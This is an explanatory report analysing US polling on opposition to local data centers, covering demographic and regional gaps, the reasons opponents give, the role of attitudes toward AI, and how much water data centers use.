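In the March survey, women opposed a local data center more strongly than men did, and white adults more strongly than non-white adults. People in the Midwest and South were more likely to oppose one than people in the West. Differences by age, education and income were small or followed no clear pattern. All of these gaps were much smaller than the 26-point gap between people who worry about the environment and people who don't.

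| Group | Total opposition | Strong opposition |
|---|---|---|
| **All adults** | 71% | 48% |
| Women | 76% | 55% |
| Men | 68% | 43% |
| White | 73% | 52% |
| Non-white | 69% | 42% |
| Ages 18-34 | 74% | 49% |
| Ages 35-54 | 73% | 51% |
| Ages 55 and over | 69% | 47% |
| College graduates | 72% | 50% |
| Some college | 72% | 54% |
| High school or less | 70% | 43% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 71% | 46% |
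| $50,000-$100,000 | 74% | 54% |
| $100,000 or more | 67% | 44% |
| Democrats | 75% | 56% |
| Independents | 74% | 48% |
| Republicans | 63% | 39% |
| Midwest | 76% | not published |
| South | 75% | not published |
| East | 68% | not published |
| West | 63% | not published |

The regional figures come from Jones, who gives only total opposition. He also reports no meaningful difference between urban and rural areas, but gives no percentages for them.

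### Which gaps are larger than sampling error?

As with the parties, the margins of error below are based on assumed group sizes, roughly in proportion to the groups' shares of the adult population. The assumed sizes are 500 women and 500 men; 600 white and 400 non-white adults; 280 people aged 18-34 and 390 aged 55 or over; 260 people with some college and 370 with high school or less; and 300 people in each income bracket. For the regions, they are 210 people in the Midwest, 350 in the South, 200 in the East and 240 in the West.

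| Comparison | Gap in strong opposition | Gap in total opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 12 ± 8.0 | 8 ± 7.2 |
| White minus non-white | 10 ± 8.2 | 4 ± 7.5 |
| Ages 18-34 minus 55 and over | 2 ± 10.0 | 5 ± 9.0 |
| Some college minus high school or less | 11 ± 10.3 | 2 ± 9.4 |
| $50,000-$100,000 minus $100,000 or more | 10 ± 10.4 | 7 ± 9.5 |
| Midwest minus West | not published | 13 ± 11.0 |
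| South minus West | not published | 12 ± 9.9 |

The gap between women and men in strong opposition is clearly larger than its margin of error. The gap in total opposition is inconclusive because it is within a point of its margin. The gap in support is more certain. In Gallup's table, 31% of men and 20% of women favored a data center, a difference of 11 ± 7.0 points. This gap is wider than the one in total opposition because slightly more women than men had no opinion.

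White and non-white adults were about equally likely to oppose a data center, as Jones writes, but white adults were 10 points more likely to be strongly opposed. Jones does not mention this gap, which is nearly as large as the one between the sexes.

Opposition in the West is 12 points lower than in the South and 13 points lower than in the Midwest, about the same as the gap between Democrats and Republicans in total opposition. Jones's description of opposition as "slightly lower" in the West and East understates these gaps. The differences between the East and each of the other regions could be due to chance.

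Some of these results may still be flukes, because there are so many pairs of groups to compare. Excluding party, the crosstab allows 11 comparisons of strong opposition. Even if no real differences existed, about two in five such tables would contain at least one false positive. Region adds six more comparisons for total opposition.

The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among all the comparisons. There are 14 comparisons for strong opposition, including those between parties, and the correction widens each margin by about half. The 12-point gap between women and men barely exceeds its new margin of 11.9 points, while the gaps by race and education fall within theirs. Correcting for six pairs of regions raises the margins for the Midwest and South to about 15 and 13 points, so those gaps fail too. The correction is cautious and misses many real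 differences, so failing it is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, not to dismiss a gap.

The differences by education and income look most like chance. In both cases, the middle group has the highest share strongly opposed. It is hard to think of a reason why people with some college would be more opposed than both graduates and people who never attended.

### What might explain the gaps by sex and race?

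An Economist/YouGov poll from late May also found women more negative than men about new data centers. The share calling them bad for the country exceeded the share calling them good by 37 points among women and 14 points among men, according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026). In Gallup's poll, opposition exceeded support by 56 points among women and 37 points among men. The gap between the sexes is therefore about 20 points in both polls, even though Economist/YouGov asked about the country and Gallup asked about the respondent's own area.

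Party can explain only a little of the gap between women and men. Women are more likely than men to be Democrats, but even if the share of Democrats were 10 points higher among women than among men, and the share of Republicans 10 points lower, strong opposition would be only about 2 points higher among women as a result. Worry about data centers' environmental impact may matter more. Three-quarters of women worried about it at least a fair amount, compared with 66% of men, and the gap in total opposition was about as large.

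Neither party nor environmental worry explains why non-white Americans were less strongly opposed than white Americans. Non-white Americans are more likely to be Democrats, so party alone would make them more strongly opposed. They also worried about data centers' environmental impact about as much as white adults did (48% a great deal, compared with 46%). The gap may have another cause, or it may be due to chance, which a second poll could help show. "Non-white" also combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and other Americans, whose views may differ.

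Opposition did not rise or fall steadily with income, but income may affect what people would accept in return for a data center. In a June survey of more than 3,200 adults, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked those who did not support a local center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 and $50,000 for those earning over $150,000. The larger amount does not necessarily mean stronger objections, because a given sum matters less to a richer household.

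### How does a data center compare with a nuclear plant?

In the same interviews, 53% of adults opposed a nuclear plant in their area, 18 points fewer than opposed a data center. The gap varied widely across groups.

| Group | Oppose a nuclear plant | Oppose a data center | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All adults** | 53% | 71% | 18 points |
| Men | 38% | 68% | 30 points |
| Women | 67% | 76% | 9 points |
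| White | 49% | 73% | 24 points |
| Non-white | 58% | 69% | 11 points |
| Ages 18-34 | 47% | 74% | 27 points |
| Ages 35-54 | 49% | 73% | 24 points |
| Ages 55 and over | 59% | 69% | 10 points |
| Income under $50,000 | 56% | 71% | 15 points |
| $50,000-$100,000 | 60% | 74% | 14 points |
| $100,000 or more | 45% | 67% | 22 points |

Women are more opposed than men to both facilities, by 29 points for a nuclear plant but only 8 for a data center. Opposition is higher to a data center than to a nuclear plant by 30 points among men and 9 among women. At least 30% of men must therefore have opposed a data center but not a nuclear plant. With equal numbers of men and women, men account for about three-quarters of the extra opposition to data centers. The 21-point difference between these two increases is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about 11 points even if separate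 samples had answered the two questions.

In Gallup's March interviews, 61% of men and 31% of women wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear energy. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 71% of people who want more emphasis on nuclear energy favor a plant nearby. Many men evidently lack this enthusiasm for data centers, even though men tend to like AI more than women do. In Navigator Research's *AI and Data Centers*, 57% of men had a favorable view of AI, compared with 49% of all adults.

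Non-white adults were more strongly opposed than white adults to a nuclear plant (40% versus 30%) but less strongly opposed to a data center, so the racial gap on data centers can't come from non-white adults generally giving milder answers. Older people were the most opposed to a nuclear plant and, by a small margin, the least opposed to a data center. The crosstab does not split men by race or age, so it can't show whether young white men account for most of the change.

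By contrast, the party gap is almost the same for the data center and the nuclear plant. Gallup's article on energy reports a gap of 19 points for the nuclear plant instead of 14, apparently because it groups independents with the party they lean toward.

Opposition to a nuclear plant is also lower than it used to be.

| Year | Oppose a nuclear plant in their area | Favor one |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 63% | 34% |
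| 2004 | 59% | 37% |
| 2005 | 63% | 35% |
| 2006 | 55% | 42% |
| 2007 | 59% | 40% |
| 2026 | 53% | 45% |

Opposition to a data center, at 71%, is 8 points above the highest opposition Gallup has recorded to a nuclear plant. But Gallup did not ask about nuclear plants between 2007 and 2026, so it has no figure for the years around the 2011 Fukushima accident, when opposition may have been higher. Gallup also described different benefits in the two questions, presenting the nuclear plant as a way to provide electricity, which everyone uses, and the data center as support for AI, which many people distrust.

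### Are younger people more opposed?

Gallup found almost no difference by age, but two other pollsters found younger adults clearly more negative. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) reports that in January, 54% of adults under 30 thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 26% of those 65 and older. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down opposition to local construction by age, both in a survey from February 17 to March 20, which overlapped with Gallup's, and again in June and July.

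| Age | Oppose, Feb.-March | Neither, Feb.-March | Support, Feb.-March | Oppose, June-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-29 | 58% | 33% | 10% | 70% |
| 30-49 | 52% | 29% | 19% | 60% |
| 50-64 | 45% | 32% | 23% | 58% |
| 65 and over | 41% | 26% | 33% | 57% |

Pew and Gallup measured different things. Pew asked only people who had heard of data centers whether the centers were mostly good or bad for the environment, jobs and three other matters (Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026)). Someone can oppose a center nearby without believing that data centers are generally harmful. If this is common among older people, they could be as opposed as young people in Gallup's poll and still be less negative in Pew's.

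Annenberg's question was much closer to Gallup's, since it also asked about construction "in your area." The results differ partly because the two polls group ages differently. Annenberg separates people under 30 and over 64, where differences are likely to be largest, while Gallup's youngest and oldest groups are broader. Regrouping Annenberg's spring figures to match Gallup's ages, assuming opinion is uniform within each bracket, reduces the gap from 17 points to about 14.

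Sampling error could account for the rest of the disagreement over total opposition. Gallup's 5-point gap has a margin of error of 9 points, so the true gap could be as large as 14. Pew's sample of 8,512 was much better suited to detecting age differences. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the disagreement over strong opposition. In Annenberg's spring survey, 44% of people under 30 and 22% of those 65 and older were strongly opposed. After regrouping the ages, the gap is about 18 points, compared with 2 in Gallup's survey. That 16-point difference exceeds its margin of error of about 13 points.

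Annenberg's neutral answer, "neither," might partly explain why the two polls differ on age. Older people did not choose it more often than the young, so they were not simply avoiding a choice. But Gallup's interviewers offered no neutral answer, and people who would have chosen one may have split differently by age without it. The regrouped Annenberg figures put support at about 29% among people 55 and over and 13% among those 18-34, compared with 28% and 25% in Gallup's survey. For Annenberg's results to match Gallup's, nearly all the undecided older people would have to choose opposition, while the undecided young would divide about 60 to 40. This is possible, but neither poll tests it.

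Another difference is that Gallup interviewed people by telephone, whereas Pew and Annenberg surveyed people mostly online. Young adults who agree to a telephone interview may differ from others their age, and weighting can correct their share of the sample without making their opinions typical. To measure this effect, a pollster would have to randomly assign half of one sample to telephone interviews and half to an online survey.

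The University of Virginia's survey used almost the same wording as Gallup's, including the mention of AI, but also offered "no opinion." It describes opposition as "intense among young adults" but common in every generation. In Gallup's own poll, younger people also worried more about data centers' environmental impact: 52% of those aged 18-34 worried a great deal, compared with 43% of those 55 and over, though that gap is within its 10-point margin of error. Younger adults probably are more opposed, and Gallup's sample was too small to show a moderate difference. The gap may be shrinking. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition rose 16 points among people 65 and over and 12 points among those under 30.

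### Why might regions differ?

Companies plan to build the most data centers in the two regions with the most opposition. Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, counted operating and planned data centers in an industry database in February.

| Region | Total opposition (Gallup) | Operating centers | Planned centers | Planned increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
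| Midwest | 76% | 655 | 419 | 64% |
| South | 75% | 1,209 | 754 | 62% |
| East (Northeast in the database) | 68% | 397 | 106 | 26% |
| West | 63% | 807 | 277 | 34% |

Much of this building is in places with little experience of the industry. The property firm JLL found that 64% of the capacity under construction in North America was in newer markets, chiefly West Texas, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Ohio, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*. All four are in the South or Midwest. Opinion fits the planned increase in centers better than the existing number, because the West has more operating centers than the Midwest but much less opposition.

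Four regions are too few to establish a link, and other evidence suggests there isn't a simple one. Seets and Radde found that people within 5 miles of an operating or planned center held about the same views of data centers' effects as everyone else. They also report that 67% of planned centers are in rural areas, compared with 13% of operating ones. Jones found no meaningful difference between urban and rural areas, although rural residents should be more hostile if nearby plans increased hostility.

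News of disputes may influence people who live well beyond 5 miles from a site. In Miklian's records, 27% of counties with a known data center project had adopted a restriction by October 2026, compared with 10% of counties without a known project. But 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions had no recorded project, so many local governments acted before any company had announced a plan. Officials made these decisions, mostly after Gallup's interviews, so they are only indirect evidence about public opinion in March.

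Party cannot explain the regional pattern. The South and Midwest vote more Republican than the East and West, and Republicans are less opposed to data centers, so party alone would produce the opposite pattern. Comparing people in the same party would therefore probably show a somewhat wider gap between regions. Gallup could check this with its March interviews, but they include perhaps 70 Republicans in the West, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

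## Why do opponents say they are opposed?

In the April survey, opponents of a local data center most often objected to the resources it would use, especially water and electricity. Fewer mentioned quality of life, living costs or pollution, and even fewer gave any single AI-related reason. Jones does not break the reasons down by party, but other surveys suggest that Democrats and Republicans mostly share the same objections, but that Democrats are more concerned about the environment.

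People's stated reasons may not be what turned them against data centers. Researchers at the University of Virginia concluded from an experiment that people are really judging the AI industry. Other evidence suggests that dislike of AI adds to the opposition, particularly among Democrats, but that local costs and a lack of local benefits matter too.

### What opponents wrote

| Reason | Share of opponents | Approximate share of all adults |
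|---|---|---|
| **Use of resources, total** | 50% | 36% |
| Water | 18% | 13% |
| Energy | 18% | 13% |
| **Quality of life** | 22% | 16% |
| **Cost of living and utility bills** | 20% | 14% |
| **Pollution, including noise** | 16% | 11% |
| **Negative views of AI** | 14% | 10% |
| **Specific worries about AI** | 13% | 9% |
| **Jobs, including AI replacing workers** | 12% | 9% |

Jones gives the figures for resources, water, energy and pollution, and says about one in five opponents mentioned quality of life and a similar share economic costs. The exact figures for those two come from The Washington Times, and the last two rows come from the news site Zeale.

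News outlets label some categories differently. The Washington Times lists 14% who were worried about "economic impacts," separately from the 20% concerned about living costs. Zeale does not mention this group, and Jones treats utility bills, the cost of living and the cost of building the centers as one set of economic concerns. The table omits the 14% because it is unclear what that category covers.

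The right-hand column assumes that 71% of adults were opposed in April, as in March. For water, the calculation is 0.18 × 0.71 = 0.128, so about 13% of all adults were opponents who mentioned water. Sampling error in the 18% alone could put the true figure between 11% and 15%.

Besides water and energy, the resources category in Zeale's summary includes general harm to the environment, wasted resources, and the loss of farmland or wildlife. Between 18% of opponents (if the same people mentioned both water and energy) and 36% (if nobody mentioned both) mentioned at least one of the two. Between 14% and 32% of opponents must therefore be in the category solely for other reasons, such as farmland.

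A pollster usually draws up the categories after reading a batch of answers. An answer saying that a data center would drain the local wells and double the electric bill would count under both water and cost of living. The seven main categories in the table add up to 147%, so opponents gave reasons in about 1.5 categories on average.

A single objection could fit more than one category. Gallup counted lost farmland as a resource concern, but counted a preference for using the land for something else under quality of life. Someone who wanted a field to remain farmland could have been placed in either group, depending on how they worded their answer and how the coder interpreted it.

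It is also unclear how many opponents mentioned AI, because the categories overlap. The three categories about AI contain 14%, 13% and 12% of opponents. The "specific worries" include misuse, ethics, privacy and relying on AI too much. If the same people gave all three reasons, only about 14% of opponents mentioned AI, but if nobody gave more than one, as many as 39% did. Zeale concluded that people object to data centers' effects on the environment and daily life, not to AI. But if 39% did mention AI, it would be the second most common subject after resources.

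### Water or electricity?

The tie between water and energy depends partly on how Gallup sorted the answers. Gallup would count an objection to the amount of power a center uses under energy, but a concern about higher electric bills under cost of living. Anywhere from 18% to 38% of opponents could therefore have mentioned electricity in some form.

When people have to choose one concern from a list, they choose electricity most often. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, surveyed 2,187 people in March and asked for their biggest environmental concern about data centers. More than 45% chose electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. The Caltech researchers suggest that worry about electricity demand may have overtaken an earlier worry about water. But Gallup found the two concerns level a month later, so the format of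 the questions is a better explanation for the difference. The Caltech survey asked everyone, including supporters, and people worried about either the environment or their bills could choose "electricity use". The two answers about water total 39%, not far behind electricity.

Water and power are also the main complaints at public hearings. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a study of hundreds of local government meetings, where 90% of public comments on data centers were negative. People who speak at these meetings are probably more hostile to data centers than their neighbors, but they raise the same subjects as Gallup's respondents.

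Gallup's open-ended question probably understates how many factors influenced opponents, because a short written answer leaves out much of what a person thinks. In its June survey, the University of Virginia asked people how much each of five factors had influenced their judgment: quality of life, local economic effects, AI development, environmental effects and effects on local resources. Close to 80% of opponents had considered all five. That probably overstates how many factors mattered, because it is easy to agree that everything on a list matters. The share of opponents influenced by their views of AI is therefore likely to be higher than Gallup's figures suggest and lower than 80%.

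### Do Democrats and Republicans give the same reasons?

The best evidence on party differences comes from Pew Research Center's January survey, which asked about five possible effects of data centers. Pew counted independents who lean toward a party as members of that party.

| Data centers are mostly bad for | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 50% | 31% | 19 points | 1.6 |
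| Home energy costs | 44% | 33% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Quality of life nearby | 37% | 24% | 13 points | 1.5 |
| Local jobs | 18% | 12% | 6 points | 1.5 |
| Local tax revenue | 15% | 10% | 5 points | 1.5 |

With roughly 4,000 people in each party, the margin of error for these gaps is about 3 points or less, so all five are probably real. Democrats were about one and a half times as likely as Republicans to see harm in most areas. In relative terms, the parties were closest on energy costs, which Republicans mentioned about as often as the environment. In both parties, far fewer people thought data centers were bad for jobs or tax revenue.

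Much of the difference comes from liberal Democrats, 66% of whom thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment and 57% of whom thought they were mostly bad for energy costs. Among moderate and conservative Democrats, the figures were 38% and 35%, much closer to the 31% and 33% among Republicans. Republicans differed little by ideology.

Pew's figures are shares of everyone in a party, whereas Gallup asked only opponents for their reasons. The two can be roughly compared by dividing Pew's figures by each party's total opposition in the March survey, assuming that nearly everyone who saw harm was an opponent. On that assumption, about 67% of Democratic opponents and 49% of Republican opponents thought data centers were bad for the environment, and about 59% and 52% would have thought they were bad for energy costs. This calculation mixes two surveys that define the parties differently,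 and some people who see harm may still favor construction. Even so, it suggests that Republican opponents are less likely than Democratic ones to object on environmental grounds but nearly as likely to object to higher bills.

The University of Virginia compared the words that opponents in each party used to explain their views. "Water" and "power" were by far the most common in both parties. "Environment" was also common in both, but Democrats used it much more. Members of both parties also wrote about resources, nature, pollution, noise and jobs.

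Word counts can hide differences between people's reasons. A farmer worried about a well and a conservationist worried about a river would both write "water," and "power" could mean electricity or corporate influence. If many Republicans think of water as a local supply they depend on, that would help explain why some Republicans in the March survey worried more about data centers' environmental impact than about the environment in general.

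The order of concerns also varies with how much people have heard about data centers. Among people who had heard a lot, 67% told Pew that data centers were mostly bad for energy costs, and 63% said the same about the environment. Among people who had heard only a little, the figures were 42% for energy costs and 48% for the environment. News about electricity bills may have changed people's minds, or people already worried about their bills may have followed the news more closely.

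### Do these worries predict who is opposed?

People can give a sensible-sounding reason that has little influence on their opinion. Pollsters can check for this by asking everyone what they expect a data center to do, then seeing which expectations best separate supporters from opponents. Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, did this in a Harvard and MIT poll of 1,000 Americans in November 2025.

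The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports on a survey that asked respondents how a large facility in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, long-term jobs, economic growth and quality of life. Ansolabehere also converted their views on four kinds of facility to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). E-commerce warehouses averaged 0.61, automobile factories 0.57, data centers 0.51 and petrochemical plants 0.37. According to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, about 40% supported a local data center and 32% opposed one, a much more favorable result than Gallup's four months later.

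Two-thirds of people thought a data center would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds thought it would create long-term jobs.

People who expected electricity prices to fall were 36 points more likely to support a data center than people who expected them to rise. Only 8% of respondents, or about 80 people, expected lower prices, so the margin of error for this comparison is roughly 11 points, even without allowing for weighting. People who expected higher prices may also have expected more pollution or fewer jobs. When Ansolabehere compared people with similar expectations about everything else, the link between prices and support was about half as strong.

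Expected quality of life was the best predictor of support. The Salata Institute says it was nearly three times as important as any other factor, while Axios reports that it was twice as important as electricity prices. The other factors mattered about equally.

Different categories may explain why only 22% of opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned quality of life. In the Harvard and MIT poll, the phrase could cover noise, traffic, jobs, pollution or the look of a place, while Gallup counted many of those concerns separately.

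The phrase is also so broad that the result is less informative than it appears. Asking whether a project would make a community better or worse is close to asking whether the respondent wants it there, so the two answers are bound to be correlated. Higher bills can also be part of what makes life worse. A woman might oppose a data center because she expects a higher electric bill to make life in her town harder. Comparing her only with people who expect the same quality of life would hide the effect of the bill. The poll is good evidence that people think about more than electricity prices, but it does not show that prices are unimportant.

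Another approach is to argue with people about their stated reasons and see whether they change their minds. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* reports that arguments about tangible costs and benefits raised support by only a few percent, and infers that physical effects on the community are mostly not the real objection. Another explanation, which the essay also offers, is that people don't believe the arguments. A resident who doubts a company's water-use figures may be sincerely worried about water and still not change her mind.

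### Are opponents really judging the AI industry?

Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centers much as they judge other large industrial projects. A year later, researchers at the University of Virginia reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes their experiment with 809 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to consider only one of four facilities within 10 miles of home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill.

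People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least. They preferred a nuclear plant to a data center, as Gallup's respondents had in March. The researchers then looked for reasons in three further sets of answers:

- **Expected benefits.** Respondents estimated how much the facility would benefit them, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country. Data centers ranked last for local benefits but almost level with nuclear plants for national ones. They were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home.
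- **Thoughts in their own words.** One in three people who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. For data centers, 15% mentioned jobs, and one in five of those were skeptical. People who considered a nuclear plant focused on safety and risk.
- **Trust in the builder.** Respondents rated whether the company would break promises, alter facts or hurt the community to get ahead. They considered data center developers the most opportunistic of the four and warehouse builders the least.

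Each facility had about 200 respondents. The 18-point gap in mentions of jobs has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is probably real. The skepticism about data center jobs is much less certain because it comes from about six people.

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute, which ran the experiment, concludes in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that people considering a data center "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large." Maura Austin, one of the researchers, said people are "channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

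The random assignment shows that people respond differently to a data center than to a warehouse, but not which feature of the data center is responsible. The two also differ in power and water use, number of employees and familiarity. Cole reports that expected benefits to the town or city strongly influenced whether people would accept a facility. That is consistent with an ordinary local objection, in which residents expect the drawbacks nearby and the benefits elsewhere, and which requires no judgment about AI.

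An August 2026 poll comes closer to isolating AI as a reason for opposition, because it compared data centers with different uses. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,007 adults, working with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors building more data centers. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports how many people opposed building more of each type of data center in the United States.

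| Use of the data center | All adults opposed | Democratic voters opposed | Republican voters opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online banking, video streaming and similar services | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Training AI models | 33% | 41% | 24% |
| **Increase** | 9 points | 14 points | 5 points |

The gap between the parties' voters was 8 points for banking and streaming but 17 points for AI training. Gallup's question mentioned AI, so dislike of AI may explain some of the party gap Gallup found. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the 9-point difference between the two gaps is roughly the most that chance could produce if the poll behind those figures had about 700 voters from each party.

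Respondents may also have imagined that a data center for training AI would be larger and use more power than one for banking. Another question in the poll, about office space for an American company's new AI laboratory, avoids this problem because the office would not need unusual amounts of water or electricity. Opposition to the laboratory was 29%, closer to the figure for AI data centers than to the figure for banking data centers. Some people evidently object to AI projects regardless of the resources they use.

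Location seems to matter at least as much. In the same poll, 46% of respondents opposed a new data center in their own community when no use was specified. That is 13 points more than the share who opposed building AI training centers somewhere in the country. If people objected only to the AI industry, they should have been just as opposed to its data centers elsewhere.

Views of AI alone also make it hard to explain changes over time. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, opposition rose 12 points between early spring and summer 2026, while broader views of AI remained stable. Something other than a worsening opinion of AI must therefore have caused the increase. Austin's explanation could still be right if people who already disliked AI came to see data centers as a way to resist it.

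Hostility toward large technology companies in general is a weaker explanation. The researcher Andy Masley points out that the companies building the biggest data centers have net positive ratings in polls, and that Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings in the country. Respondents to the University of Virginia's survey also liked warehouses best. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026) summarizes Masley's view that higher bills and noise matter more. However, the popularity of warehouses does not rule out hostility to AI companies in particular, because few people associate warehouses with AI.

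The small shares of opponents in Gallup's poll who mentioned AI are therefore not strong evidence against the University of Virginia's conclusion. Gallup asked why they would oppose construction in their area, which encourages local answers. Distrust of AI companies could also lead people to give those answers. If a developer promises to recycle its cooling water and pay for its own power lines, a resident who considers the company dishonest will still expect the wells to run low and bills to rise, and would probably write "water" when asked for a reason.

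## How far do the facts support the worries about water, power, pollution and bills?

All four worries have a basis in fact, but how much each matters depends on where a data center is and how its owner cools and powers it. Data centers use little of the country's water but can use a large share of a single town's supply. They use almost 5% of US electricity, and that share is rising fast. They have raised the cost of power in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, though nationally, faster growth in demand was associated with lower prices until at least 2024. On-site air pollution and noise mainly affect people nearby.

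Most of the available measurements cover data centers of every kind, including those for banking or video streaming, and not only AI data centers.

### How do data centers use water?

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a data center has to move that heat outdoors. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes a common design with three loops. Air or liquid carries heat away from the computers. Chilled water then carries the heat to a chiller, a machine that transfers it to a separate stream of water flowing to a cooling tower outside. The tower sprays this water through moving air, and some of it evaporates, taking the heat with it. The operator has to replace what evaporates. Evaporation also concentrates the minerals in the remaining water, so the operator regularly drains and replaces some of that too.

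A dry cooler instead blows outdoor air across sealed pipes, like a car radiator, so no water evaporates. But dry cooling has usually taken more electricity. According to company figures collected in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), water-cooled centers can use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially on summer days when the grid is busiest. This gap may shrink because some new AI computers can be cooled with much warmer liquid, which lets dry coolers work efficiently in more climates.

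Residents can't tell from the phrase "closed-loop" how much water a center will use. In a closed loop, the same water circulates through sealed pipes. Masanet estimates that filling the pipes for a center with 100 megawatts of computers takes no more water than about eight American homes use indoors in a year. But a center with a sealed loop can also have a tower outside that evaporates water every hot day. Han and colleagues describe a center under construction in Indiana that will cool its computers with a closed-loop system. Its owner has also secured 8 million gallons a day of local water capacity for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

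Data centers' water use varies widely with their design and climate. In 2024, five of the largest operators consumed from 0.10 to 1.36 liters of water on site for each kilowatt-hour their computers used. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research organization, reports that individual centers withdraw from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day.

### Is it a lot of water?

Nationally, data centers use a small share of the public water supply. The University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* puts it at about 0.3%. Their use is growing, however. US data centers used about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026).

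That share somewhat understates their effect, because data centers evaporate about three-quarters of the water they take. Other customers of public water systems return most of theirs down the drain, consuming only about 12%. If data centers keep using as much water per kilowatt-hour as in 2024, Han and colleagues expect them to account for 0.6 to 1.1% of withdrawals from public systems in 2030, but 4 to 7% of consumption.

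Power plants use far more water to generate data centers' electricity than the centers use on site. Anderson and Stellato's *Thirst for Data* estimates that the plants used 211 billion gallons for this in 2023, twelve times the on-site total. Most of this isn't drinking water, so it doesn't compete directly with household use. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out that the power plants may also be in another river basin. A town that insists on dry cooling can therefore save its own water while increasing water use elsewhere.

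Estimates that combine the two kinds of water use differ widely. Masanet reviewed 31 of them and gives the formula they generally rely on:

total water = (E × W) + (E × P × G)

Here E is the electricity used by the computers, W is the water used on site per kilowatt-hour, P is the center's total electricity use divided by E, and G is the water that power plants use per kilowatt-hour. Masanet then combined low and high values from published work on the United States.

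| Assumption for 2030 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by computers (E) | 295 billion kWh | 612 billion kWh |
| Water consumed on site per kWh (W) | 0.22 liters | 2.5 liters |
| Water consumed at power plants per kWh (P × G) | 1.15 liters | 13.3 liters |
| **Total water consumed** | about 107 billion gallons | about 2,550 billion gallons |

The high total is 24 times the low one. On-site use alone would range from 17 billion gallons, the same as in 2023, to about 400 billion. Neither extreme is a good forecast, because the high figure for power plants relies on data from 1995 to 2000, when the country generated its electricity differently, and the low figure leaves out hydropower.

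Hydropower complicates estimates of data centers' water use because water evaporates from the reservoirs behind dams. An analyst who attributes all of that evaporation to electricity gets 84 liters per kilowatt-hour. One who subtracts the water that would have evaporated without the dam, then divides the rest among electricity, irrigation, recreation and the reservoir's other uses, gets 4.3 liters. A large national total may therefore reflect how the analyst counted reservoir evaporation more than how data centers operate.

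Local effects are easier to measure, and some are large. Water systems must be able to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, when evaporative cooling uses the most water. At a data center in Iowa, water use in the busiest month was 4.3 times the monthly average. A planned AI data center in Wisconsin is expected to use 23,000 gallons on an average day, but the capacity requested for it is 700,000 gallons a day, about 30 times as much, because it would need water for cooling on only a few very warm days.

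Many towns lack the spare water capacity to meet a large data center's peak demand. Han and colleagues estimate that a center that cools 100 megawatts of computers by evaporating water generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day at its peak, and more in hot climates. In the latest national survey of spare treatment capacity, from 2006, systems serving between 10,000 and 50,000 people could spare an average of 0.84 million gallons a day. When a developer asked for about 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the county's water authority said, "we just don't have the water."

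The Dalles, a drought-prone Oregon city of about 16,200 people, shows how much of a city's water one company can use. Google's share rose from 12% in 2012 to a third in 2024, according to *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026). Anderson and Stellato put Google's use in 2025 at about 550 million gallons, nearly 40% of the city's total.

The city now wants to enlarge its reservoir, which fills mainly from a small river in a basin where threatened salmon and steelhead live. Environmental groups say Google is the reason. The mayor, Richard Mays, said Google was "really not a factor" and that the city had planned the expansion anyway. However, the city's population has grown by only about 1,700 in 15 years, and in its 2024 water plan the city set aside a million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user, the same amount Google was using. Groundwater is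 also limited. An aluminum smelter once drew so much that the state listed the area as critical, and levels began to stabilize only after the smelter closed. Google later bought the site and transferred the smelter's pumping rights to the city.

Even in a dry region, a data center may not be the most water-intensive use of land. The University of Arizona's Water Resources Research Center (2026) reports that data centers in Arizona used an average of 6.3 acre-feet of water per acre (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). Feedlots and dairies around Phoenix and Prescott used 1.4, but that covers only water used on the premises, not water for the crops that feed the cattle. Among 30 data centers around the country, water use ranged from 0.5 to 59.2 acre-feet per acre.

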